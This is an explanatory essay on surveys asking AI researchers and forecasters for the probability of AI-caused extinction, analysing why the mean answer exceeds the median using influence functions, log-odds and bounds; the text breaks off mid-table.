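# Extreme answers and the gap between mean and median p(doom) in expert surveys

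## Asking experts for a probability: the surveys, the mean and the median

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power. The most general version of the question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The mean is higher than the median because, while half of the respondents gave 5% or less, a minority gave much higher numbers, some close to 100%.

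People who work on AI risk use p(doom) to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The term started as shorthand in online discussion and spread to newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, lists public estimates from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). According to the chapter, "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people with different numbers may therefore have different events in mind. Surveys reduce this problem by asking many people the same question, though the wording differs between surveys.

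### The question and what an answer means

AI Impacts asked respondents to type in the probability that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question has no deadline and is not conditional on AI reaching some level of ability. A second version names human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and a third adds a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the three versions.

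The event covers more than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the group wanted to include outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer is for literal extinction. Grace thinks that share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments.

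An expert's answer of 5% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident that person is on a scale from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). It is not a frequency like a manufacturer's report that 5% of its hard disks fail within a year. Anyone with enough disks can check that figure by counting, but there is no population of human futures to count. Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through bets. Someone whose degree of belief is 5% should regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This explanation doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar.

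The answer is also hard to check afterwards. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of a hundred unrelated events has a good record if about five of them happen. A single event provides no such record. If humanity comes through the century unharmed, that will refute neither an estimate of 5% nor one of 40%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the Hungarian news site Portfolio's report on the latest round of the survey, notes that the figures are expert estimates of a risk without precedent, not calculations from measured frequencies.

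Readers can also easily misread a median probability of 5% as meaning that one researcher in twenty expects a catastrophe. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes this mistake when it says that 5% of the experts in the 2016 round predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. According to AI Impacts, 5% was the median probability that respondents gave.

Some critics reject these surveys for treating people who build AI systems as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues concede much of this. Their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and the answers differ so much that only some of them can be near the truth. Grace makes only a modest case for the results, which she asks readers to treat as "rough estimates". She argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that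 governments deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology also rely on some guess about its dangers. Her argument supports the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it gives much less support to any particular figure, so it leaves open whether 5% or 16.2% is the better one to quote.

### Who runs the surveys

The survey behind these figures is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the later rounds invited authors from six venues. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people, and offered them $50 each. It kept the invitation vague so that worry about AI would not decide who took part. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and about half of the respondents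 saw the most general version of the extinction question. The latest round dates from December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The researchers suspect that the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

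Other researchers have borrowed the ESPAI wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, discussed below, adapted it for the audience of an event at Harvard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the question word for word, and also asked for a lower and an upper bound for each estimate. ESPAI respondents give only a single number, which doesn't show how firmly they hold it. A person who has thought about the matter for years and a person who has just made up a figure may both write 5%.

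The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs two projects of a different design. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), subject experts and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) estimated the risk of several catastrophes, including AI, up to the year 2100. They then debated the estimates and could revise their own. The later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel that the institute repeatedly asks new questions. According to the Greek site insider.gr's version of a *Bloomberg* article, the institute also questions experienced forecasters and the public, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

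Scoring works for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, but it helps much less with extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on predictions of human-level AI, which makes it difficult to judge their calibration (how well stated probabilities match what happens). Surveys can also differ in the event they ask about. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That definition would include an AI-caused plague that killed a billion people but left civilisation intact, which the ESPAI wording would not. Only the ESPAI wording would cover a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died.

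Surveys of AI safety researchers are smaller and draw on people who already consider the risk important. Astral Codex Ten discusses one by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, who questioned people working in "AI safety and governance". We would expect a higher typical answer from people whose careers are about reducing the danger, so the survey cannot represent AI researchers at large. Samples of AI authors may also be biased, because people who choose AI as a profession may be more hopeful about it than others, and those who find talk of extinction silly may not reply.

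### Four statistics on ten invented answers

The following ten answers are invented. No survey produced them, but they resemble the 2023 results in several respects and are short enough to work through by hand:

0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The **mean** is the sum of all answers divided by their number. The sum here is 163.1, so the mean is 16.3%.

The **median** is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, so half of the respondents are at or below it and half are at or above it. With an even number of answers, the median is by convention the mean of the middle two. Here both are 5%, so the median is 5%.

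The **interquartile range** (IQR) is the distance between the answer that cuts off the lowest quarter of respondents and the answer that cuts off the highest quarter. One way to find these is to take the median of the lower five answers (1%) and the median of the upper five (20%), which gives an IQR of 19 percentage points. Statistical programs often use a slightly different rule and would give about 16 for this short list. With more than a thousand answers, the choice of rule usually matters little.

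The **threshold share** is the percentage of respondents who gave at least a stated probability. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, so the share at that threshold is 40%. Only three gave more than 10%. In a real survey, the two counts can differ widely because many people answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage, but the chart it refers to counts everyone who gave 10% or more.

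The mean of the invented list is 11.3 points above the median, or about 3.3 times as large. In the 1,321 real answers, the mean was 11.2 points above the median, or 3.2 times as large, and the IQR was 19 points. But two sets of answers can have the same mean, median and IQR and still differ. If the last two people in the invented list had both said 60% instead of 40% and 80%, all three measures would be the same, but the share of people who think a catastrophe more likely than not would rise from one in ten to two in ten.

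### Skewed answers and the meaning of "heavy-tailed"

Answers like these are skewed to the right. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to ninety-five points above it, and the people in the upper half have spread out over much of that range. High answers therefore raise the mean by more than low answers can lower it. Writers sometimes call such answers heavy-tailed, but in statistics that term applies to quantities such as personal wealth, where values thousands of times larger than the typical one turn up regularly and a few cases can make up much of the total. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so with a median of 5% the highest possible answer is only twenty times the median.

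The published standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is another sign of the skew. In 2023 it was 23 points, larger than the mean of 16.2%. If the answers followed a symmetric bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, about a quarter of them would be below zero, and a probability can't be negative.

The gap between the mean and the median therefore depends on where the median lies. When it is near 50%, there is as much room below it as above, so very pessimistic and very optimistic answers can cancel out. Before the talks at the Harvard event, for example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median in the 40% to 60% range and a mean of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

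All of this assumes that the distance between two probabilities is their difference in percentage points, which makes 5% and 0.01% almost the same answer. For other purposes, a chance of one in twenty is very different from one in ten thousand. The log-odds scale keeps such differences visible. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, each one-unit step makes the odds ten times larger or smaller.

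This is how far the invented answers lie from their median on each scale:

| Answer | Distance from the median in percentage points | Log-odds (base 10) | Distance from the median in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | no finite value | infinite |
| 0.1% | −4.9 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| 1% | −4 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| 2% | −3 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| 5% (two people) | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| 20% | +15 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
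| 40% | +35 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| 80% | +75 | +0.6 | +1.9 |

In percentage points, the person who said 80% is by far the furthest from the middle, and the person who said 0.1% is very close to it. In log-odds, the two are about equally far from it. The answer of 0% can't be placed on the log-odds scale, because zero has no logarithm. If that person had said one in a million instead, they would be 4.7 units from the middle, more than twice as far as the person at 80%, and the long tail would be on the side of the near-zero answers. Extreme respondents, those who answer near 0% or near 100%, therefore exist at both ends, and the choice of scale determines which end stands out. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in ESPAI stand for much smaller numbers, but adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. That is true in percentage points, but an average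 of the log-odds could change a great deal.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania describes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale (for small probabilities, this is nearly the same as log-odds). Suppose the spread were perfectly even. The median would be the midpoint between 0.1% and 100% on that scale, which is the square root of 0.1 × 100, or about 3.2%. The mean would be (100 − 0.1) divided by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 14.5%. The mean would be more than four times the median, even though no answer is far from the others on that scale. A large gap between mean and median can therefore arise because respondents disagree about the order of magnitude of the risk, even if no small group of eccentrics has distorted the survey.

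## What respondents answered, and how large the gap is

In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers and in two smaller surveys of AI safety specialists, the mean answer was eight to eleven percentage points above the median. The medians ranged from 5% to 30%, so a gap of about ten points made the mean three times the median in one survey and only a third larger in another.

### The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI

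The 2023 round had a general question, with a mean answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and two narrower versions. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10% for the 661 people whose version named human inability to control AI as the cause. For the 655 people who were asked about only the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. The standard deviation was larger than the mean for all three versions, at 26 points for loss of control and 22.2 points for the 100-year version.

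Because respondents were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups come from the wording or from chance. The standard error of a mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers) measures how much the mean varies by chance. For the general question it is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or about 0.6 points, so the mean of a sample that size would usually fall within about 1.2 points of the population's mean. The mean for loss of control is 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general question, which is more than chance would usually produce. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general.

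The 2022 round was much smaller, with 738 respondents. Of these, 149 answered the general question, with a mean of 15.7% and a median of 5%, and 162 answered the loss-of-control version, with a mean of 20.5% and a median of 10%. The interquartile ranges were 19 and 29 points, exactly as in 2023. With 149 answers, the standard error of the mean is 1.8 points, so some of this close agreement is luck. Still, AI Impacts found nearly the same medians, means and spreads in 2023, when it invited authors from more venues, so a few odd respondents in a single round could not have produced these results.

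Grace and colleagues also published the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, which ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions of the question. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because its median was 10%, which requires at least half of the answers to be 10% or higher, while the other two versions had medians of 5%. The loss-of-control median was twice the other two, but its share of answers at 10% or more was at most about ten points higher.

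### The round of December 2024

The most recent figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the paper on the December 2024 round. Portfolio (2026) gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. The 1,489 people who answered across the three versions gave a mean of 18.2%; 51% of them answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news item, reports a rounded mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the same 1,489 answers.

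For the general question, the median doubled in about fourteen months while the mean rose by only two points. The share of people who answered 10% or more helps show which statistic better reflects how much opinion changed. In 2023, that share was 51.4% for the loss-of-control version, 41.2% for one of the others, and somewhere between 41.2% and 50% for the third. Weighted by the number of people who answered each version, the overall share was between 44% and 48%. By the end of 2024 it was 51%. This increase of three to seven points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, because many people answer with one of those two numbers and few seem to choose anything in between.

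The mean also changed modestly, rising by about a tenth, from 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in 2024, when the three versions are weighted in the same way. The press accounts do not give the standard deviation for 2024, but if it was close to that of 2023, the increase is about twice its standard error. A small real rise in concern is therefore likely, but not certain. The mix of versions may also have differed between the two years, and only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15% in 2023.

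For the general question, the gap between mean and median shrank from 11.2 points to 8.3, and the ratio of mean to median fell from 3.2 to 1.8. The mean rose, but the median rose more, moving from one common answer to the next. So the smaller gap doesn't mean that the most pessimistic respondents became more moderate.

In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed a different group of AI researchers, 103 in all. More than four in ten gave a probability of at least 10% to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is within the range AI Impacts found across the three versions of its question in 2023. But with 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten points in either direction, and "catastrophe" may cover events far less severe than extinction.

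### Zeros, high answers and the idea of two camps

A mean of 16% and a median of 5% could arise if most respondents think the risk is negligible and a separate group expects disaster, or if opinions range continuously from very low to very high. The published statistics for 2023 rule out the simple form of the first possibility and limit how many respondents can have given the most extreme answers.

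The interquartile ranges indicate that fewer than a quarter of respondents answered exactly 0% in any version of the question. The range for the general question was 19 points. If its lower quartile were zero, its upper quartile would be 19%, an answer hardly anyone gives. Quartiles of 1% and 20%, both common answers, would give the same range. The loss-of-control version's range of 29 points fits quartiles of 1% and 30%. The 100-year version's range of 19.9 points fits quartiles of 0.1% and 20%, so about a quarter of the people asked that version gave 0.1% or less.

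If the upper quartile for the general question was 20%, then fewer than a quarter of respondents gave 50% or more. Cantelli's inequality limits how many could have given answers near certainty. In any set of numbers with standard deviation s, the share at least k points above the mean can't exceed s²/(s² + k²). The mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points. An answer of 90% is 73.8 points above the mean, so at most 23² / (23² + 73.8²), or 8.9%, of respondents gave 90% or more. The true share was probably much lower, because the limit is reached only if everyone else gave the same answer.

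A survey split into two camps could have the same mean (16.2%) and standard deviation (23 points) as the real one. If everyone in the optimistic camp answered 2%, the other camp would need to contain about 28% of respondents, all answering about 53%. But the real survey had many more people in the middle. In the two-camp survey, the upper quartile would be 53%, compared with the real 20%, and only 28% of respondents would have given 10% or more, when the real share was at least 41.2%.

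The 2024 figures also suggest that respondents weren't split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty. Of all respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so a quarter answered between 10% and just under 25%, where two such camps would leave few people or none. The 26% with the highest answers averaged at most about 60%. That is the average needed to produce the overall mean of 18.2% if everyone else gave the lowest answer possible, which is zero for those below 10% and exactly 10% for those in the middle.

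A continuous spread fits much better, provided that the distances between answers are measured in odds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* plots the 1,321 answers to the general question in much this way, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that the answers follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on 5%, and that one standard deviation is a tenfold change in the odds. About two thirds of respondents would then be within a factor of ten of the middle, in odds. Turned back into probabilities, the curve gives the following results, next to the ones that Grace and colleagues published:

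- a mean of 15.5% (published: 16.2%)
- a standard deviation of 22 points (published: 23)
- an interquartile range of 19 points (published: 19)

A single curve with one centre and one width therefore comes close to all three statistics without a separate group of pessimists. The fit doesn't prove that the answers have exactly this shape, because real answers, unlike the smooth curve, pile up on round numbers, and a small extra cluster at 50% or 90% would hardly change the three statistics. But the large gap between the mean and the median doesn't require such a cluster.

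The curve also gives rough estimates of how many respondents gave extreme answers. It implies that about 10% answered 50% or more, slightly over 1% answered 90% or more, and about 4% answered below 0.1%, some of whom presumably wrote zero. The real share at 50% or more is likely higher, partly because 50% is a popular answer and partly because the curve's mean is slightly too low. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 round in December 2024, with new charts and the code for its calculations.

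So many respondents answered 5% that a few missing optimists would not have changed the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* considers the possibility that the least worried people dropped out before reaching the extinction questions, or skipped them. On its most pessimistic assumption, the true medians would be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers (the 45th percentile is the answer that 45% of respondents are at or below). Both are still 5%. The mean would change only slightly. If the least worried 5% of people were missing and would all have answered zero, adding them would lower the mean for the general question from 16.2% to about 15.4%.

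### Whether worried researchers produce the gap

Many people suspect that those who already worry about AI are more likely to take part in these surveys. Katja Grace thinks this is probably true of existential risk researchers, but that there are too few of them to affect the results much. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, which describes the topic as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

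This is good evidence that the median isn't due to worried researchers. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which depends more on the size of the high answers. Grace and colleagues note that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, so leaving them out would probably lower the mean even if the median stayed at 5%.

If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the topic gave an average answer of 40%, about as high as the safety researchers discussed below, removing them would lower the mean for the general question from 16.2% to about 13.5%. That is still 2.7 times the median of 5%. This group could account for perhaps a quarter of the gap between mean and median (2.7 of the 11.2 points), and the rest would come from people who think about the topic much less often.

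Other groups differed too, though Grace doesn't think they change the overall picture. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. More replies from women might have lowered the mean a little, but only about one in ten of those invited were women. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at about 84% of the average rate and had higher medians on the extinction questions, so more replies from them would have raised those estimates.

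### Forecasters, safety specialists and an audience at Harvard

The XPT asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, a narrower event than ESPAI's because it leaves out disempowerment. The median was 3% for the 29 AI experts in the tournament and 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters. Many ESPAI answers were first guesses. XPT participants answered after reading background material and debating, but their answers agreed no more closely than those in ESPAI.

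Among the superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, and some people answered exactly zero. On an ordinary percentage scale, half of the answers form a tight clump just above 0%, although they differ by many orders of magnitude. Because the median is so low, one high answer is enough to pull the mean above it. A single answer of 38% among the 88 would add 0.43 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the group's median.

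The AI experts in the tournament answered more like the ESPAI respondents. Apart from two far lower answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about one in a thousand to near certainty. A perfectly even spread over that range has a mean of about 14.5%, as calculated above, so the experts' mean was probably above 10%, or at least three times their median of 3%. The disagreement was greater for earlier dates. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, and their answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause extinction eventually can still believe that it is almost impossible within a few years, while someone else expects powerful AI soon.

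People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the chance that the future will turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. They gave a mean of about 30% and a median of 20% for this happening because of too little technical research on AI safety, and a mean of about 40% and a median of 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both questions cover outcomes in which AI kills nobody, such as a rich and peaceful future that falls far short of its potential, which may partly explain the high answers.

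A more recent survey, from February 2026, covered 59 leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risks. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 34%, and the median was 25%. Even in this fairly uniform group, the answers differed by at least a factor of 100. The respondents all chose to work on the problem, so their answers reflect the views of specialists who take the risk seriously. A similar survey of specialists who reject it would probably have a median close to zero.

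At the far end is the Harvard audience, whose answers centred on about 50% before the talks.

The table sets out the surveys for which both statistics are available. The ratio is the mean divided by the median.

| Survey and event | Answers | Mean | Median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022: AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 10.7 | 3.1 |
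| ESPAI 2022: the same through loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| ESPAI 2023: AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| ESPAI 2023: loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ESPAI 2023: AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| ESPAI 2024: AI advances | part of 1,489 | 18.3% | 10% | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Safety researchers 2021: future much worse through too little safety research | 44 | about 30% | 20% | about 10 | 1.5 |
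| Safety researchers 2021: future much worse because AI doesn't do what was intended | 44 | about 40% | 30% | about 10 | 1.3 |
| Safety leaders 2026: extinction by 2100 | 59 | 34% | 25% | 9 | 1.4 |
| Harvard audience, before the talks | – | 50.5% | 40–60% | near 0 | about 1 |

### Why the ratio falls as the median rises

The ratio of mean to median is about 3 where the median is 5%, about 2 where it is 10%, and below 1.5 where it is 25% or more. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. The mean can be at most halfway between the median and 100%, which happens when half of the people answer the median and the other half answer 100%. With a median of 5%, the limit is 52.5%, or 10.5 times the median. With a median of 30%, it is 65%, a little more than twice the median. A group of safety researchers with a median of 30% therefore could not have a ratio of 3.2, however extreme its highest answers were.

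But the real means are far below these limits, and the limits don't explain why the gap should be about ten points in nearly every row. A better explanation is that the groups disagree to a similar degree and differ mainly in where their answers are centred. The bell curve that fits the general question in 2023 makes it possible to test this. Keep its width the same, so that one standard deviation is still a tenfold change in the odds, and move only its centre:

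- With a centre of 20%, the curve gives a mean of 31.5%, and the safety researchers had about 30%.
- With a centre of 25%, it gives 35%, and the safety leaders had 34%.
- With a centre of 30%, it gives 38%, and the safety researchers had about 40% on their other question.
- With a centre of 50%, it gives exactly 50%, because the curve is then symmetrical, and the Harvard audience had 50.5%.

The safety surveys played no part in choosing the width of the curve, and yet it predicts their means to within about two points.

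The prediction is worse for a median of 10%. The curve gives a mean of 22%, but the three ESPAI results with that median have means between 18.3% and 20.5%. The likely reason is that many respondents answered exactly 10%. Only 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more in the loss-of-control version of 2023, and 51% did across all versions in 2024, so the median only just reached 10% in both cases. Some of the people who answered 10% probably had a slightly lower number in mind. If the curve is centred on 7.5% instead, it gives a mean of 19.2%, in the middle of the survey results.

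If two groups disagree equally in terms of odds, the group with the lower median will have the higher mean-to-median ratio. The high ratio in ESPAI is therefore not evidence that AI researchers disagree more than safety specialists do, or that their surveys attract more eccentrics. The ratio is also a poor way to compare survey rounds, since it fell by almost half between 2023 and 2024 when the median moved by one step.

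Arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the groups disagree to a similar degree, though. That observation rests on a few published statistics, two of the groups had only 44 and 59 members, and the groups were asked about different events. With so few answers, the mean of a safety survey could easily be four or five points too high or too low, so the close match with the curve is partly luck. The XPT superforecasters don't fit the pattern. If 88 people followed a curve of this width, their highest and lowest odds would typically differ by about five powers of ten. The superforecasters' highest and lowest odds differed by eleven, even with the zeros excluded.

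The format of the question also affects the gap, even when the same people answer. AI Impacts asks nearly all respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was only 9%, so the gap was four points instead of eleven. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022.

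## How much each respondent counts in the mean, the median and the share above a threshold

The ten invented answers from the start (0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%) have a mean of 16.3%.

Every person has the same weight in the mean, which is 1/n in a survey of n people and one tenth here. Each person therefore adds to the mean in proportion to their answer. The person at 80% adds 8 points and the person at 40% adds 4, which together make up 12.0 of the 16.3 points. The five people with the lowest answers add 0.8 points between them.

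The table shows what happens to each statistic when one person changes one answer and the other nine stay as they are.

| Change | Mean (16.3%) | Median (5%) | Share at 10% or more (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% becomes 99% | +1.9 points | no change | no change |
| one 5% becomes 10% | +0.5 points | rises to 7.5% | rises to 50% |
| 10% becomes 9% | −0.1 points | no change | falls to 30% |
| 0.1% becomes 40% | +4.0 points | rises to 7.5% | rises to 50% |
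| 1% becomes one in a million | −0.1 points | no change | no change |

Every respondent counts in the median, but only by which side of the middle their answer is on. If the median stays between 5% and 10%, a respondent who changes from 0.1% to 40% raises it exactly as much as one who changes from 5% to 10%, because each moves one answer from the lower side to the upper side. A respondent who changes from 80% to 99% was already on the upper side, so the median stays the same.

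### The influence function

Robust statistics studies which estimates stay reliable when some of the data are wrong or unusual. Peter Huber laid much of its foundation in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). Frank Hampel worked out how to measure a single observation's effect on an estimate in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), and statisticians now call his measure the influence function.

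The idea is to start with a very large group of answers, mix in a tiny fraction ε of new people who all answer x, see how far the statistic moves, and divide the movement by ε. If F stands for the original answers and T for the statistic, then

IF(x) = the limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T(F with a fraction ε of answers at x) − T(F)] / ε

For the mean, the new value is (1 − ε) × mean + ε × x. Subtracting the old mean and dividing by ε leaves

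IF(x) = x − mean

The influence of an answer on the mean therefore grows steadily with its distance from the mean.

For the median, suppose all the new people answer above it. To have half of the enlarged group on each side again, the median must move up past a fraction ε/2 of the original answers. How far that is depends on how densely the answers lie around the middle. If f is that density, then

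IF(x) = 1/(2f) for x above the median, and −1/(2f) for x below it

The share s of people who answered at least c depends only on which side of c each answer falls. An answer x has an influence of 1 − s on that share if x is at or above c, and −s if x is below c.

Dividing the influence by the number of respondents gives roughly the effect of one more person. The general question in ESPAI 2023 had 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%. One more answer of 100% would have raised the mean by 0.063 percentage points, and one more answer of 0% would have lowered it by 0.012 points. It therefore takes about five answers of 0% to offset one answer of 100%.

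The mean depends most on the few respondents with high answers. The median depends on those near the middle, since only they can move it by changing their answers slightly. The share above a threshold depends on those near the threshold for the same reason. Whether those are the right respondents to give the most influence depends on how the statistic is used.

### How close the median was to doubling

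The formula for the median assumes that answers are spread smoothly around the middle, but so many people type exactly 5% or 10% that for a real survey it is better to count respondents. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general question, 51% did on the loss-of-control version and 41% did on the 100-year version.

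On the general question, 47% of the 1,321 respondents, or about 620 people, answered 10% or above. The median is the 661st answer in order of size, so it would have risen from 5% to 10% if about 40 more people had answered at least 10%. If those 40 people had moved from 5% to 10%, the share at or above 10% would have risen by three percentage points and the mean by only 0.15 points.

Chance alone could nearly have done this. In a random sample of 1,321 people, the number who answer at or above a value near the median typically varies by up to about 36 in either direction (twice the standard error, which is half the square root of 1,321). The median in the loss-of-control version was even closer to changing. Of the 661 respondents, 340 gave 10% or more, and at least 331 had to do so for the median to be 10%. If ten of those 340 had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%,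 and chance could easily change the count by 25.

The doubled median for loss of control therefore depends on the difference between 51% and 47%, which is a little under twice its standard error.

### The breakdown point

Hampel also introduced the breakdown point, and David Donoho and Huber gave a version of it for finite samples in *The Notion of Breakdown Point* (1983). The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push a statistic beyond any limit. In income data, one false record of a trillion dollars can ruin the mean, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is practically zero in a large survey. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, because it stays within the range of the genuine values as long as most of the records are genuine.

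This result is the usual reason for preferring the median when a few respondents might be joking, careless or fanatical. The reason is weaker for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. If a fraction ε of the answers is replaced, each of those answers changes by at most 100 points, so the mean changes by at most ε × 100 points. If one answer in a hundred is false, the mean shifts by at most one point, even if every false answer is 100% and the true answers were 0%.

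The median has no such guarantee for small changes. Replacing 1% of the 2023 answers would not have moved it, but replacing about 3% could have doubled it. Replacing a tenth of the answers with 100% could have raised the median to the original 60th percentile, which lies between 10% and 20%, and the mean by up to ten points, to about 26%. The median is still less sensitive to a large number of absurd answers. But when answers cluster at two values and the middle respondent is near the border between them, a few people with reasonable answers can change the median a lot.

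### What the median and the standard deviation say about the mean

A news report may give only the median, m, written here as a number between 0 and 1. The mean can then be at most halfway between the median and 100%, as explained earlier. It is also at least m/2, because at least half of the respondents answered m or more and nobody answered less than zero. In short:

m/2 ≤ mean ≤ (1 + m)/2

If the median is 5%, the mean can be anywhere from 2.5% (half of the respondents say 0% and the rest say 5%) to 52.5% (half say 5% and the rest say 100%).

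The standard deviation narrows this range, because the gap between the mean and the median can never be larger than the standard deviation. The proof has three steps. First, the gap is the average of the differences between the answers and the median, in which answers above and below partly cancel. It can't exceed the average distance from the median, where nothing cancels. Second, the median is the point with the smallest average distance to all the answers, so the average distance from the median is no larger than the average distance from the mean. Third, the average distance from the mean is no larger than the standard deviation, because squaring gives extra weight to answers that are far away. With μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and E for the average over all respondents, this is

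|μ − m| ≤ E|x − m| ≤ E|x − μ| ≤ σ

In 2023, answers to the general question had a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 23 points. A mean is never more than one standard deviation from the median, so the mean could not have been above 28%.

The standard deviation also sets a lower limit on the mean. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of the squared answers can't exceed the mean, and therefore σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ). With σ = 0.23, the mean has to be at least 5.6%. A median of 5% and a standard deviation of 23 points are therefore enough to show that the mean was between 5.6% and 28%, and so higher than the median. The actual gap of 11.2 points was about half the largest gap that the standard deviation allows.

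The choice of statistic matters less when respondents agree more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found a standard deviation of only 4.6 points among the answers of 241 language models. A mean and median cannot differ by more than one standard deviation, and here they were 10.2% and 10.0%.

### Which respondents supply the 16.2 points

The mean can also be split into the contributions of different groups of respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of human answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, so the 66 highest answers were all 70% or more and the 66 lowest were all zero.

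Combined with the quartiles inferred earlier (1% and 20%), the median (5%) and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more (47%), these figures limit how much each group can have added to the mean. The limits for the 20% to 70% row also rely on the parts adding up to 16.2.

| Respondents, from lowest to highest answer | Their answers | Points they add to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0% to 1% | 0 to 0.25 |
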